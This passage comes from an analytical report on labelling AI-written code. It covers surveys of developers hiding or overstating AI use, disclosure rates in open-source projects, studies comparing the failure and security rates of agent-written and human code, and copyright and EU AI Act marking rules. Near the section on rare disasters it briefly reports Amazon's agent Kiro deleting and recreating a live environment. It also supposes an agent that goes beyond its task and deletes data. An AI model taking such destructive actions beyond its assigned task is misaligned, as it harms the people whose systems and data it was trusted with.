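| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

These gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and its wording drew attention to human explanation. The pattern is still informative. The AI label made the most difference for restructuring, where reviewers often take a person's word that nothing else has changed. It made little difference for security-sensitive code, because reviewers wanted an explanation from everyone.

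Reviewers also reported treating AI-written changes differently when they arrived. Only 19.2% applied the same entry criteria to AI-written and human-written changes, and 13.4% reviewed AI-written changes last. A contributor whose change is reviewed last could easily lose more than the 2 hours in the model.

Evidence from actual reviews suggests a smaller penalty for disclosing AI use. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment with code that people had written before October 2021, some of it labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent longer on the labelled sections but did not examine them more closely. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. The extra rounds could be due to the code itself as much as the label.

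*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) compared 14,300 commits from public projects. Commits that explicitly credited an AI tool drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than the rest, but the tone of the comments was neutral either way. Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and related phrases, so the study mostly compares clear mentions of AI with vague ones. It leaves out developers who hid their AI use completely, whose savings are the subject of the model.

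Direct evidence that labels get changes rejected predates language models. In an experiment cited by Butler and colleagues, engineers rejected patches more often when the patches were labeled as machine-made. Those patches were attributed to a program working alone, whereas most developers who label a change today take responsibility for it themselves.

### How many people hide it

Surveys of office workers suggest that hiding AI use is common. Fortune (2025) reported that 48.8% of more than 1,000 American workers surveyed by WalkMe, a software company, admitted hiding their use of AI to avoid judgement. The share was 53.4% among top executives, so fear of a boss can't be the only cause. In a survey of 48,340 people worldwide by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own, according to a summary by Briefly.

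Reasons for hiding AI use include ambition as well as embarrassment. EMARKETER's *AI at work* reports that 32% of workers in a six-country survey kept their AI use secret from their employers. Of these, 36% liked having a "secret advantage", and 27% did not want people to question their abilities. Lighter review would do little to encourage the first group to disclose their AI use, since they would lose their advantage by doing so.

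Hiding AI use may be getting less common. In a 2026 WalkMe survey of 2,037 American workers, 32.5% admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). None of these surveys was specifically about programmers, and several came from companies that sell workplace software. Some respondents may also not have admitted hiding their AI use, so the true shares could be higher.

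### How little public projects disclose

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, counted the places where developers say they used AI to create something. In February 2024, they searched the commit messages, code comments and documentation of 14,785 GitHub projects for mentions of ChatGPT and Copilot. They found 1,292 admissions in 156 of the projects (about 1%). One project accounted for 1,000 of them because its developers reused Copilot's descriptions of their pull requests as commit messages.

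More recent disclosure rates are also low. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, counted disclosures from January to September 2026 in 11 quantum computing projects and 8 other scientific projects. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests disclosed AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median project of the other group. But in a separate survey of people who work with quantum software, 715 of 917 (78%) said they used AI for quantum tasks.

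One of these figures is a share of pull requests and the other is a share of people, some of whom may use AI only to read research papers. But if 78% of contributors used AI, each in just one pull request out of ten, about 7.8% of pull requests would be AI-assisted. That is 18 times the share that disclosed AI use in the median quantum project. Much of that gap may not be due to dishonesty, because only 3 of the 11 quantum projects had a pull request form with a question about AI.

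A few conscientious people can also distort the totals. In one project Li and colleagues examined, half of the commits in 2026 disclosed AI use, but one maintainer wrote 1,107 of the project's 1,145 labelled commits. An estimate of contributors' honesty based on that project would mostly reflect one person's behavior.

The format of a disclosure also affects whether software detects it. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 181,555 commits by students on a design course and found no co-author trailers from coding agents. Students who credited AI did so in ordinary prose. Software that reads only trailers would have detected no agent use on the course.

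### When managers reward AI use

Developers whose managers want them to use AI have a reason to overstate their use. *What is Tokenmaxxing* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley trend in which employees use as much AI as they can to impress managers and co-workers. The trend got the name "tokenmaxxing" in 2026, after the tokens in which AI companies measure use.

Amazon is the best-documented case. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) reported in October on the company's attempt to rank AI use. That month, Amazon told engineers in new guidelines that AI would be central to their work but that usage was not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026)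 reports that Amazon also warned that treating token counts as performance targets can drive up costs. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) had reported in July that other employers were losing patience because their costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity.

These engineers could inflate their usage figures without lying. If an employee asks an agent to rewrite a file five times and discards every version, the log will accurately record the tokens used but overstate how much AI contributed to the product.

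Other employees overstate their AI use or skills more directly. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 28.3% admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026) found that 26% of workers had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. If a manager sets a target for AI use, these workers have to start using it, admit they don't use it, or exaggerate.

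### One record for rewards and scrutiny

Some employers may want a single record of AI use both to reward developers and to decide which changes need closer review. Suppose a company counts every AI-labelled change towards a target and sends each one to a second reviewer, and a developer values the credit as much as 1 hour of work. The table shows what the developer would report if they expected never to be caught.

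| Change | Written by | Value of the credit | Delay from extra review | Report that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling fix | Person | 1 hour | 5 minutes | AI |
| New test | AI | 1 hour | 30 minutes | AI |
| Login edit | AI | 1 hour | 4 hours | Person |
| Database migration | AI | 1 hour | 6 hours | Person |

AI wrote three of the four changes, but the record lists only two as AI-written, and a person wrote one of those. The second reviewer therefore checks the spelling fix and the test, while the two changes that could do serious damage, both written by AI, get only ordinary review.

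Adjusting the reward doesn't solve this. The developer will report the spelling fix truthfully only if the credit is worth less than 5 minutes, and the migration only if the credit is worth more than 6 hours, so no single value produces four true reports. Penalizing false labels in both directions could produce them, but the company would need another way to find out who wrote each change.

Automatic records reduce lying but don't change the incentives behind it. A developer can still have an agent fix spelling to raise their recorded AI use, then copy a migration from a private chatbot, which goes unrecorded. A company that wants to measure overall AI use and also label individual changes would do better to keep the two separate. It could estimate AI's share of the work from team totals, without crediting individuals, and show each change's label only to its reviewers.

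### Honest mistakes

Many developers who leave out a label aren't trying to hide anything. Some don't know that a rule exists, as the kernel's maintainers found. Others read the policy and still don't know whether to disclose AI use. Hora and colleagues found that 46.6% of the 281 policies they studied gave no explicit guidance on this. Another 4.6% stated that disclosure was not required, including the Python project's, which says only that disclosure is appreciated.

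Even a detailed form can be ambiguous. PicoClaw, another open-source project, requires every contributor to choose one of three levels of AI involvement, according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*. The lowest covers changes in which AI provided "suggestions or none at all". A contributor who accepted a dozen AI suggestions and one who used no AI would both truthfully choose it, so the project can't count how many changes were AI-assisted.

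Developers also disagree about which code should be labelled as AI-written. Those who told Kashif and colleagues that they don't declare AI code often said they had modified it extensively. Others compared AI to online documentation or a programming forum, which nobody expects them to credit. A developer who thinks extensive editing removes the need for a label would break Rust's rule, under which editing never changes the code's origin, without meaning to deceive anyone. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports a similar split among office workers. Younger employees mainly feared judgement, while older ones who kept quiet mostly saw no need to mention AI.

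Forgetting is harder to measure, because people can't report what they have forgotten. Developers are most likely to forget light help such as code completions, which they may accept dozens of times a day and not think about again.

Heavy penalties for leaving out a label can punish honest mistakes and make people overstate their AI use. A maintainer who finds an unlabelled AI-written change usually can't tell whether its author lied, forgot or misread the policy, so a penalty large enough to deter liars falls on all of them. Suppose that labelling a change as AI-written loses its author 2 hours, and that maintainers wrongly suspect 5% of unlabelled hand-written changes and impose the same 40-hour penalty on their authors. Someone who used no AI then loses an average of 2 hours by leaving the label out, the same as by adding it. If the penalty were any larger, they would lose less time by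 falsely labelling their work as AI-written.

### Making the truth cheap

Projects could get more honest labels by offering an amnesty that lets contributors correct a missing or wrong label without penalty, which would help those who forgot or misunderstood. The amnesty should end once a reviewer asks about AI use, because otherwise a contributor who was hiding it could wait to be asked before correcting the label. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) found a related approach in many open-source projects, which ask for disclosure while stating that they don't intend to police tools. Whether these assurances produce more labels is untested.

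The evidence that default labels affect disclosure is somewhat better. In Kraishan's sample, 80.5% of the commits that mentioned Claude credited it explicitly, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Claude Code adds its trailer by default, whereas a developer who accepts a Copilot completion has usually had to write any credit by hand. The two tools also differ in how much of a change they typically write, so the default can't explain the whole gap. *Agent or Human?* notes that the default for listing Copilot as a co-author in Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, changed in three consecutive releases. Comparing the share of labelled commits before and after each change may be a cleaner test.

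Asking contributors directly probably also increases disclosure. All eight of the non-quantum projects that Li and colleagues studied ask about AI in their pull request forms, and their median disclosure rate was about ten times that of the quantum projects. But the two groups differ in other ways, and even the higher rate was under 5%. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research that linked adopting an AI policy to more disclosure, but also to more extensive exchanges during review. Contributors may find those exchanges useful or may see them as a drawback of disclosing AI use.

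The most direct remedy is to give every change the same review whether or not it has a label. In the model, this cuts the time a label adds from 2 hours to the few seconds it takes to write, and even a small penalty outweighs that. No experiment has tested whether contributors would then disclose more. The Microsoft result suggests that reviewers can ignore a label where nearly everyone uses AI. Engineers there said they were comfortable disclosing, but Butler and colleagues didn't measure how often they did.

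If AI-generated and human-written code get the same review, reviewers can't use the AI label to decide which code needs more attention. The label can still help people trace faults or estimate how much code AI writes. A project could also apply equally strict review to everyone's code where mistakes are most dangerous. Rahman and colleagues' respondents already do roughly this with security-sensitive code, where few would accept a change from anyone without an explanation and 78.2% gave the AI-generated version the same rating as the human-written one.

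## Whether AI-written changes are riskier than human ones

Among changes that are the same size, touch the same part of a program and do the same kind of job, AI-written ones may fail more often than human ones, or in ways that ordinary checks miss. If so, authorship belongs in a risk score, and a team has a reason to find out who wrote each change. If both kinds fail equally often and in the same ways, knowing the author adds nothing to the score.

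Raw failure rates can't show whether AI-written changes are riskier, because developers give AI different work from what they do themselves. Suppose small changes fail 2% of the time and large ones 8%, regardless of who writes them. If 75% of AI-written changes are large but only 25% of human-written ones are, AI-written changes will fail 6.5% of the time and human-written ones 3.5%. The AI rate is almost twice as high only because more of the AI-written changes are large. In this example, a team that already knows a change's size can't predict failure any better by also knowing who wrote it.

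### Acceptance, later fixes and reverts

Much of the research on agents uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents submitted on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), these pull requests were identified by the agents' bot accounts, labels that the agents' platforms add and traces in the commits. Researchers mostly study a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. OpenAI's Codex submitted 65% of these.

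Projects generally accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) cites acceptance rates of 35% to 64%, depending on the agent, against 76.8% for people. But the comparison depends on the choice of projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) uses a selection from the same collection in which projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 76% of people's.

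Rejection is also a poor measure of risk. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had rejected 46% of the bug fixes from four agents. But *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research that found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests. Research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) suggests that many of the others duplicate existing work or lapse because a reviewer stops responding. And if a project rejects a faulty change, it never reaches users.

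Outcomes after a merge are more informative. *Who Finishes the Job?* looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one within 30 days. Two people judged a sample of the candidates, and a language model that agreed well with them judged the rest. Fixes followed 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with an uncertainty range of 1.10 to 2.39. This is the clearest public evidence that agents' changes are riskier, but the comparison controls only for project and period, so differences in the size or type of work could explain some of the gap.

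Findings on reverts, in which a project undoes a change, are less consistent. Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days, while Khosravani and Mockus compared commits that had traces of an agent with other commits in the same projects.

| Agent | What researchers counted | Agent's revert rate | Human revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Pull requests | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Devin | Pull requests | 14.5% | 11.5% |
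| GitHub Copilot | Pull requests | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | Pull requests | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | Pull requests | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | Commits | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | Commits | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | Commits | 1.38% | 1.03% |

The five agents in Kraishan's study have a pooled revert rate of about 7.7%, which makes agents look safer than people, but excluding Codex raises the rate to 13.0%, which makes them look riskier. A rule that treats all AI-written code alike would miss these differences between agents, although the differences may also come from the tasks that developers give each agent. Kraishan's rates are probably too high for both agents and people, because they count any later revert message on the file that a pull request changed most, even if the message concerns someone else's work.

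Khosravani and Mockus also examined the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. However, the count leaves out bugs that agents fixed. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merged work came from the agent that wrote it, so the count could miss most of the agents' faults.

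*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes to the commits that caused the bugs. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain such a commit. The agents' rate fell over time, which may be because models improved, but people have also had less time to find the bugs in newer changes.

### Security flaws in public code

To decide which code AI had written, Wang and colleagues combined the five strongest of the seven prose detectors they had tried. If the most precise of the five gave at least 90% confidence that the code was AI-written, they counted it as such. Otherwise they averaged the five results, giving that detector double weight. The combined detector was right 71.8% of the time on a test with equal amounts of AI and human code, and its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the human code.

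They applied the detector to commits from GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities. It labelled over 75% of the vulnerabilities as introduced by people and the rest as introduced by AI. But a detector with that false positive rate would attribute 29% of the vulnerabilities to AI even if people had introduced all of them. The study's estimate of AI's contribution to code in 2022, 60–68%, is also far above the roughly 30% that Daniotti and colleagues estimated for American contributors at the end of 2024. The most likely explanation is that the detector mislabelled human code as AI-written.

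The types of flaw might still differ. The detector attributed to AI about half of the flaws in one category of badly escaped output, where a program fails to neutralise characters that other software could treat as commands, and 43% of those in one category of weak cryptography. Severity was almost the same, with a median of 7.0 out of 10 for AI and 7.1 for people, but attackers could exploit 86.8% of the AI-labelled flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the others. However, the detector may partly have picked out web code rather than AI-written code. Web and application code made up 56% of the AI samples in the collection that Wang and colleagues used to choose and test the detector, compared with 26% of the human samples.

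Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for comments in which developers credited code to any of 11 AI tools, such as "by ChatGPT". They then matched each comment to the function or file it described. In manual checks, the comment did describe the matched code as AI-generated for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

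They then matched this code with older code of similar length from the same project and in the same programming language. The older code predated the project's first known use of AI, so people probably wrote it. The final comparison included 36,855 AI-written functions and other parts of files, and 7,471 whole files.

CodeQL, an automated checker, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. Much of the difference came from alerts about unused or ineffective code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost the same, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI-written code and 0.52 for human code. AI-written code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

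The commits containing AI-written code were smaller than the human ones and less likely to fall within 30 days before a release. They looked about as stable as human commits after a week, but by 90 days their code had been changed more often than human code and was slightly more likely to have needed a fix. Much of this difference came from a few pieces of code that people changed repeatedly. Studies that stop after a week or two would not detect it.

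A simple count of alerts can also mislead. Kraishan searched for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found them in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's figure was 9.5%, but its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people. *AIRA* (2026) compared 300 files from AIDev with 300 human files from before 2022, and serious findings were 32% more common in the AI-written files. For TypeScript, the human rate was about twice AI's, but removing a single human file made AI's rate about 1.5 times the human one.

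### What companies' own records show

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses better evidence of authorship. Google's tools record whether a person or an AI feature produced each piece of code as it enters the editor. The study followed those records through review and into production, covering 3.52 million changes between April 2025 and April 2026. Its detailed comparisons concern C++, which Google uses where speed matters.

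| Outcome for C++ | AI-generated compared with human-written |
|---|---|
| Failed builds | About 1.3 times |
| Review comments that block a change | 1.92 times |
| Reverts after submission | About 0.9 times |
| Warnings about correctness and safety, per line | 0.94 times |
| Warnings about efficiency, per line | 1.23 times |

The AI-generated changes were larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33 for human-written ones. The figures for builds, comments and reverts aren't adjusted for size, so size could explain much of the extra trouble before submission. It can't explain the difference in warnings, which were measured per line. AI-generated code used about twice as many explicit loops and less than half as many calls to C++'s standard library. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more in mostly AI-written functions than in human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more.

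Google's results therefore suggest that AI-written code has different kinds of faults from human code, not just more faults. Reviewers and automated tests seem to catch most of the serious errors, while inefficient code gets through. Knowing whether AI wrote a change would do little to improve a risk score that predicts outages, but it could help a tool that looks for wasted computing power. The result depends on Google's checks, and a project with fewer tests might accept changes that Google would have stopped.

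*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It relied on the company's own "created-by-ai" label, which covered about 90% of pull requests by the end of that period. The study compared each developer's labelled and unlabelled work from the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the company merged both equally often. Developers were also no more likely to follow a labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

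He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they didn't control who applied the label and suspect that safer changes may be more likely to get it. Once 90% of pull requests carry a label, the remaining 10% are also an odd comparison group, since they may be changes that developers found too delicate for AI or forgot to label.

Even good records miss errors that are corrected before code is committed. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined transcripts from a program that Claude wrote entirely, and found that in 15 of the 105 times Claude generated code, it introduced an error that it corrected before any commit. Only four of these errors were in the program, and the rest involved its tests. Nobody has a comparable figure for people, who also correct mistakes before they commit their work.

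### How mislabelling hides or creates a difference

These studies face a circular problem. To find out whether authorship matters, researchers must first know who wrote the code, and each way of finding out favours a particular kind of AI-written code:

- Comments and labels come from people who are open about using AI, and who may also check its work more carefully.
- Detectors find code that looks typical of AI. They are more likely to miss code that a developer has rewritten, which may also be the code that someone has checked most thoroughly.
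- Agent accounts miss everything a person submits.

This helps explain why the studies' results differ even on basic facts such as the size of AI-written changes. These were smaller than human changes in Mao and colleagues' sample but nearly three times as large at Google. A developer who adds a comment crediting ChatGPT is often marking one function, while Google's records also include long sessions with agents.

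Khosravani and Mockus found a similar split between pull requests and commits. Codex has 814,522 pull requests in AIDev, but they could trace only 843 commits to it. Claude Code has 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. New features made up 45% of Devin's classifiable pull requests but 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A study of Devin's pull requests would therefore cover a different mix of work than a study of its commits.

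Even an explicit label can be hard to interpret. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* left out Codex because its label did not show what Codex had contributed to a fix. Kraishan included Codex, and that choice determined whether agents as a whole looked safer or riskier than people.

If researchers mislabel changes at random, the measured difference between AI and human failure rates will be smaller than the real one. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 changes, 10% of which fail, and people wrote 1,000, 5% of which fail. If researchers mislabel a random fifth of each group, about 9% of the changes labelled AI and 6% of those labelled human will fail, so the measured gap will be about three percentage points instead of five.

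| Researchers' label | Written by AI | Written by people | Failures | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 800 | 200 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 9% |
| Human | 200 | 800 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 6% |

The real difference is 5 percentage points, but the researchers see 3. AI's failure rate is really twice the human one and appears to be only 1.5 times as high. The general formula is:

```
apparent difference = real difference × (a + h − 1)
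```

Here a is the share of AI labels that are right and h is the share of human labels that are right. In the example, the measured difference is 5 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 3 points. With the error rates of Wang and colleagues' detector, it would be about 2.2 points if AI and humans had each written half the changes. If AI had written only 10% of them, it would be about 0.9 points, because most of the changes labelled as AI-written would be human. A study that finds no clear difference may therefore have missed a substantial one.

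Mislabelling that isn't random can make AI-written and human changes appear to fail at different rates when they don't. Suppose there are 1,000 of each, and both kinds fail 8% of the time. Careful developers submit half of the AI-written changes, and 4% of these fail. Careless developers submit the other half, and 12% fail. If only the careful developers label their AI-written changes, the labelled group fails 4% of the time, while the unlabelled group, which combines the careless developers' 500 AI-written changes with the 1,000 human ones, fails 9.3% of the time. AI-written changes then appear less than half as risky as human ones.

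Matching changes more closely by size and project doesn't fix this, because the labels depend on how careful the developer is. Google avoids much of the problem by recording authorship in the editor. An experiment can avoid it too, because the researchers decide who uses AI. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers later extended code that others had written with AI's help, and the code showed no sign of being harder to maintain. But experiments usually involve small tasks and can't easily measure failures that take months to appear.

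### More changes and rarer disasters

Even if AI-written changes are individually no riskier than human ones, a company can have more faults in total because it makes more changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them cause faults, for a total of 20 faults. If it makes 3,100 changes a month and AI halves the fault rate, it has 31 faults. To keep the total at 20, the rate would have to fall to about 0.65%.

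Something similar happened with reverts at that company. He and colleagues estimated that AI use multiplied each developer's pull requests by about 1.8 and their reverts by about 1.4, so there were fewer reverts per pull request but more reverts overall. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed also fell from 89% to 68%.

Published counts of AI-related vulnerabilities are mostly totals. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* scanned 46,831 security advisories and listed 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI-written code between May 2025 and March 2026. According to its description of the method, its software traces each fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw and checks that commit for an AI tool's signature. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported that the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15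 in February and 35 in March.

That rise could come from more AI-written code, more visible signatures or riskier code, and the count can't show which. Dividing 78 by 46,831 doesn't give AI's share of the flaws either. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the figure is a lower bound and that the remaining cases were not necessarily human-written. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, a program that has more than 300 advisories and appears to be heavily AI-written. The team could confirm only about 20 cases because most of the traces were gone.

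Average failure rates can also hide rare but severe faults. Suppose 5% of human changes and 4% of an agent's changes cause an ordinary fault that takes 2 hours to repair. Suppose also that one agent change in 10,000 goes far beyond its task and deletes data that takes 5,000 hours to restore. The average repair time is then 0.1 hours per human change and 0.58 hours per agent change, even though the agent causes fewer faults. A study of 6,774 agent changes, the number that *Who Finishes the Job?* started with, would have about a 51% chance of containing no such disaster. If it did contain one, the disaster would add no more to the revert rate than a trivial mistake would.

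Some of these incidents involve no code change. When Amazon's agent Kiro deleted and recreated a live environment, the damage came from a command it ran, so a comparison of commits would not include it. Limiting the agent's access can prevent this kind of accident, but requiring a second reviewer for AI-written code doesn't.

Studies of fault types are more useful here than averages. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) identifies 87 types of problem that developers attribute to AI-generated code, drawing on commits that fix such code, conversations with AI tools and 20 interviews. Reviewers can use a list like this to decide what to look for. It doesn't show that people make these mistakes less often, because the study collected only problems that developers had blamed on AI.

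### Whether findings about older models still hold

In an early laboratory test that Kraishan cites, about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable. The researchers had chosen situations where security mistakes were likely, and Copilot could only complete code at the time. Agents can now run tests and revise their work, so the 40% figure is no longer a useful estimate of how often new AI-written changes are vulnerable.

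Recent papers can test old models. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* appeared in September 2026 but tests older coding models, including DeepSeek-Coder, which produced faulty Java in more than 85% of attempts. Defect counts also depend heavily on the checker. Leaving out one common kind of warning cut the paper's count for human-written Python from about 429,000 to 227,000.

AIDev's agents date from the first half of 2025, so its figures for acceptance, fixes and reverts describe products that have since changed. Google's data run until April 2026 but mix several generations of models, including early ones that only completed lines. Data from He and colleagues include the months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but the researchers couldn't separate the effects of successive models even on how much developers produced, because each release coincided with a rapid rise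 in use. A team that wants to know a current agent's failure rate will have to measure it on its own recent changes.

The measurement problems are likely to remain after the measured rates are out of date. Newer models don't make random mislabelling less misleading, and they probably increase the number of changes further. The types of fault may change quickly, because they depend partly on what developers ask for. When Tran and colleagues had a model rewrite 50 C++ functions, it produced 11% fewer efficiency warnings if told which kinds of inefficiency to avoid than if given only basic instructions. Two teams using the same model could therefore get different faults from it.

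## Which laws and official purposes need to know the author

A project can set its checks by risk without asking who wrote a change, but a law may still require that information. The US Copyright Office asks applicants about AI-generated material because American copyright protects only what people create. Most security and safety rules apply to what the finished software does, regardless of who wrote it.

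### Registering a program's copyright

Copyright exists as soon as a person writes original code, but owners need to register it before they can sue over copying in federal court, as SIIA, the American software industry's trade association, notes in its letter to the Copyright Office, *Artificial Intelligence and Registration of Computer Software* (2024). Those who register before the copying starts can also claim lawyers' fees and statutory damages, which are sums set by law.

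The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content in a work and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They don't have to disclose every trace of AI. Under the test in the Office's *Registration of Works with AI*, the transcript of a talk, they must disclose an AI-generated part if it would be creative enough to support a copyright claim had a person made it.

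In the earlier example of a 100-line change, the agent's 40 untouched lines would probably pass that test, so the applicant would have to disclose them. The 10 autocompleted lines probably would not if scattered among the developer's own. The 20 edited lines are harder to classify, because the developer can claim only what the editing added.

In practice the disclosure can be much less exact, because companies register whole programs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. Copyright Office allows registration of computer programs* (2025) lists a chatbot for the food service industry whose registration excludes "source code generated by artificial intelligence". It adds that Adobe and IBM have registered programs containing AI-generated code. To write an exclusion like the chatbot's, an applicant needs to know that AI wrote a substantial part of the program, but not which lines.

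The duty also applies to programs that companies have already registered, and the Office can cancel a registration if the owner doesn't comply (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025, *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful*). A company may therefore have to work out what AI wrote long after its developers have forgotten. American courts are more lenient about honest mistakes. Wrong information makes a registration useless in a lawsuit only if the applicant knew it was wrong and the Office would have refused the application if it had known the truth.

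SIIA asked the Office to relax the rule for software because it considered the existing duty a burden. It proposed that applicants state only that they used AI tools and certify human authorship. It argued that engineers make creative choices when they decide which suggested lines to keep, change, combine or delete, and that a developer can become the author through a series of increasingly specific prompts if they then review and alter the result enough.

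The argument about editing is stronger than the one about prompts, because selecting and arranging material can be creative. In January 2025 the Office concluded that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. SIIA also describes the duty as covering all use of AI coding tools, but the Office's test excludes trivial amounts. In an October 2026 blog post, LPAR still treated the 2023 guidance as the expected procedure.

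A simple statement that AI helped would soon apply to almost every program, so the Office would learn very little from it. SIIA answers that few cases reach court, and that judges can examine authorship in those that do. But a court may need much more detail than the Office does. If a rival copies one 300-line module, the owner has to show that people contributed enough to that module, which a statement about the whole program can't establish. Line-by-line tool records and saved drafts would be useful evidence, although the rival could object that the records miss pasted and retyped code.

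### Whether unlabelled code weakens open-source licences

Linux and GCC use versions of the GNU General Public License, or GPL. It lets anyone modify a program, but people who distribute their modified version must offer its source code under the same terms. These terms are enforceable because copyright would otherwise forbid copying the program. LPAR claims that missing labels will make Linux's licence unenforceable, based on the Copyright Office's disclosure requirement. It argues that if nobody can identify the AI-generated parts, nobody can claim copyright in the work, and companies can keep their versions of Linux private.

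Code without human authorship has no American copyright, but the argument's conclusion is too broad. The Copyright Office's guidance, which LPAR quotes, lets applicants claim their own contributions and their creative arrangement of human and AI material. An unlabelled commit from 2026 also doesn't affect the copyright in code that people wrote in 2006. A company that ships Linux copies both, so whoever wrote the older code could sue over the older code alone.

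Missing labels also cause trouble for anyone who wants to copy the code. Suppose AI wrote 100,000 lines of a million-line program, and nobody knows which ones. A company that wants only the unprotected lines can't safely take any file, because it may contain a person's work. Accurate labels would show the company which lines it could take. The uncertainty may help the company in court, though, because the owner has to prove that the copied code is theirs.

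Licence enforcement doesn't always depend on American copyright registration. German courts have enforced the GPL since 2004. In the United States, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, sued the television maker Vizio in 2021 under contract law. Neither route would help much with a program that AI wrote entirely, because people could copy the code freely without accepting its licence. LPAR's concern is therefore more serious for new projects written mostly by agents than for Linux. Developers of those new projects would benefit from keeping evidence of what people designed, wrote and rearranged.

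### Europe's duty to mark AI-generated text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems generating "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark the output so that software can detect that it came from AI. Program code is text in the ordinary sense, and the article doesn't explicitly exempt it. The experts' first draft of a code of practice for the article, which an Italian legal site published as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), called software code "a specific type of AI-generated text" and asked for advice on feasible ways to mark it.

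The European Commission resolved the question in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. The Commission's answers to common questions, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, list source code among the outputs that providers don't have to mark. William Fry's *Part 1* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft guidelines, explains that the Commission regarded code as a technical output that would not mislead people. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still interpret "text" more broadly, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

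William Fry expects the exception to cover comments inside the code but not separate documentation. If an agent writes a function and a user manual, the agent's provider would have to mark only the manual. Pull request descriptions are harder to classify because they are ordinary prose, but mostly other developers read them.

Marking that prose would not help maintainers much. Companies that sign the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) agree to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, because its results for such text can be misleading. Claude Code's typical commit message is 73 words, or about 100 tokens, so it would be too short even if the duty covered it. Providers may also log their systems' output so that others can check whether a text came from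 those systems. Logging would probably suit code better than a watermark, but it is optional.

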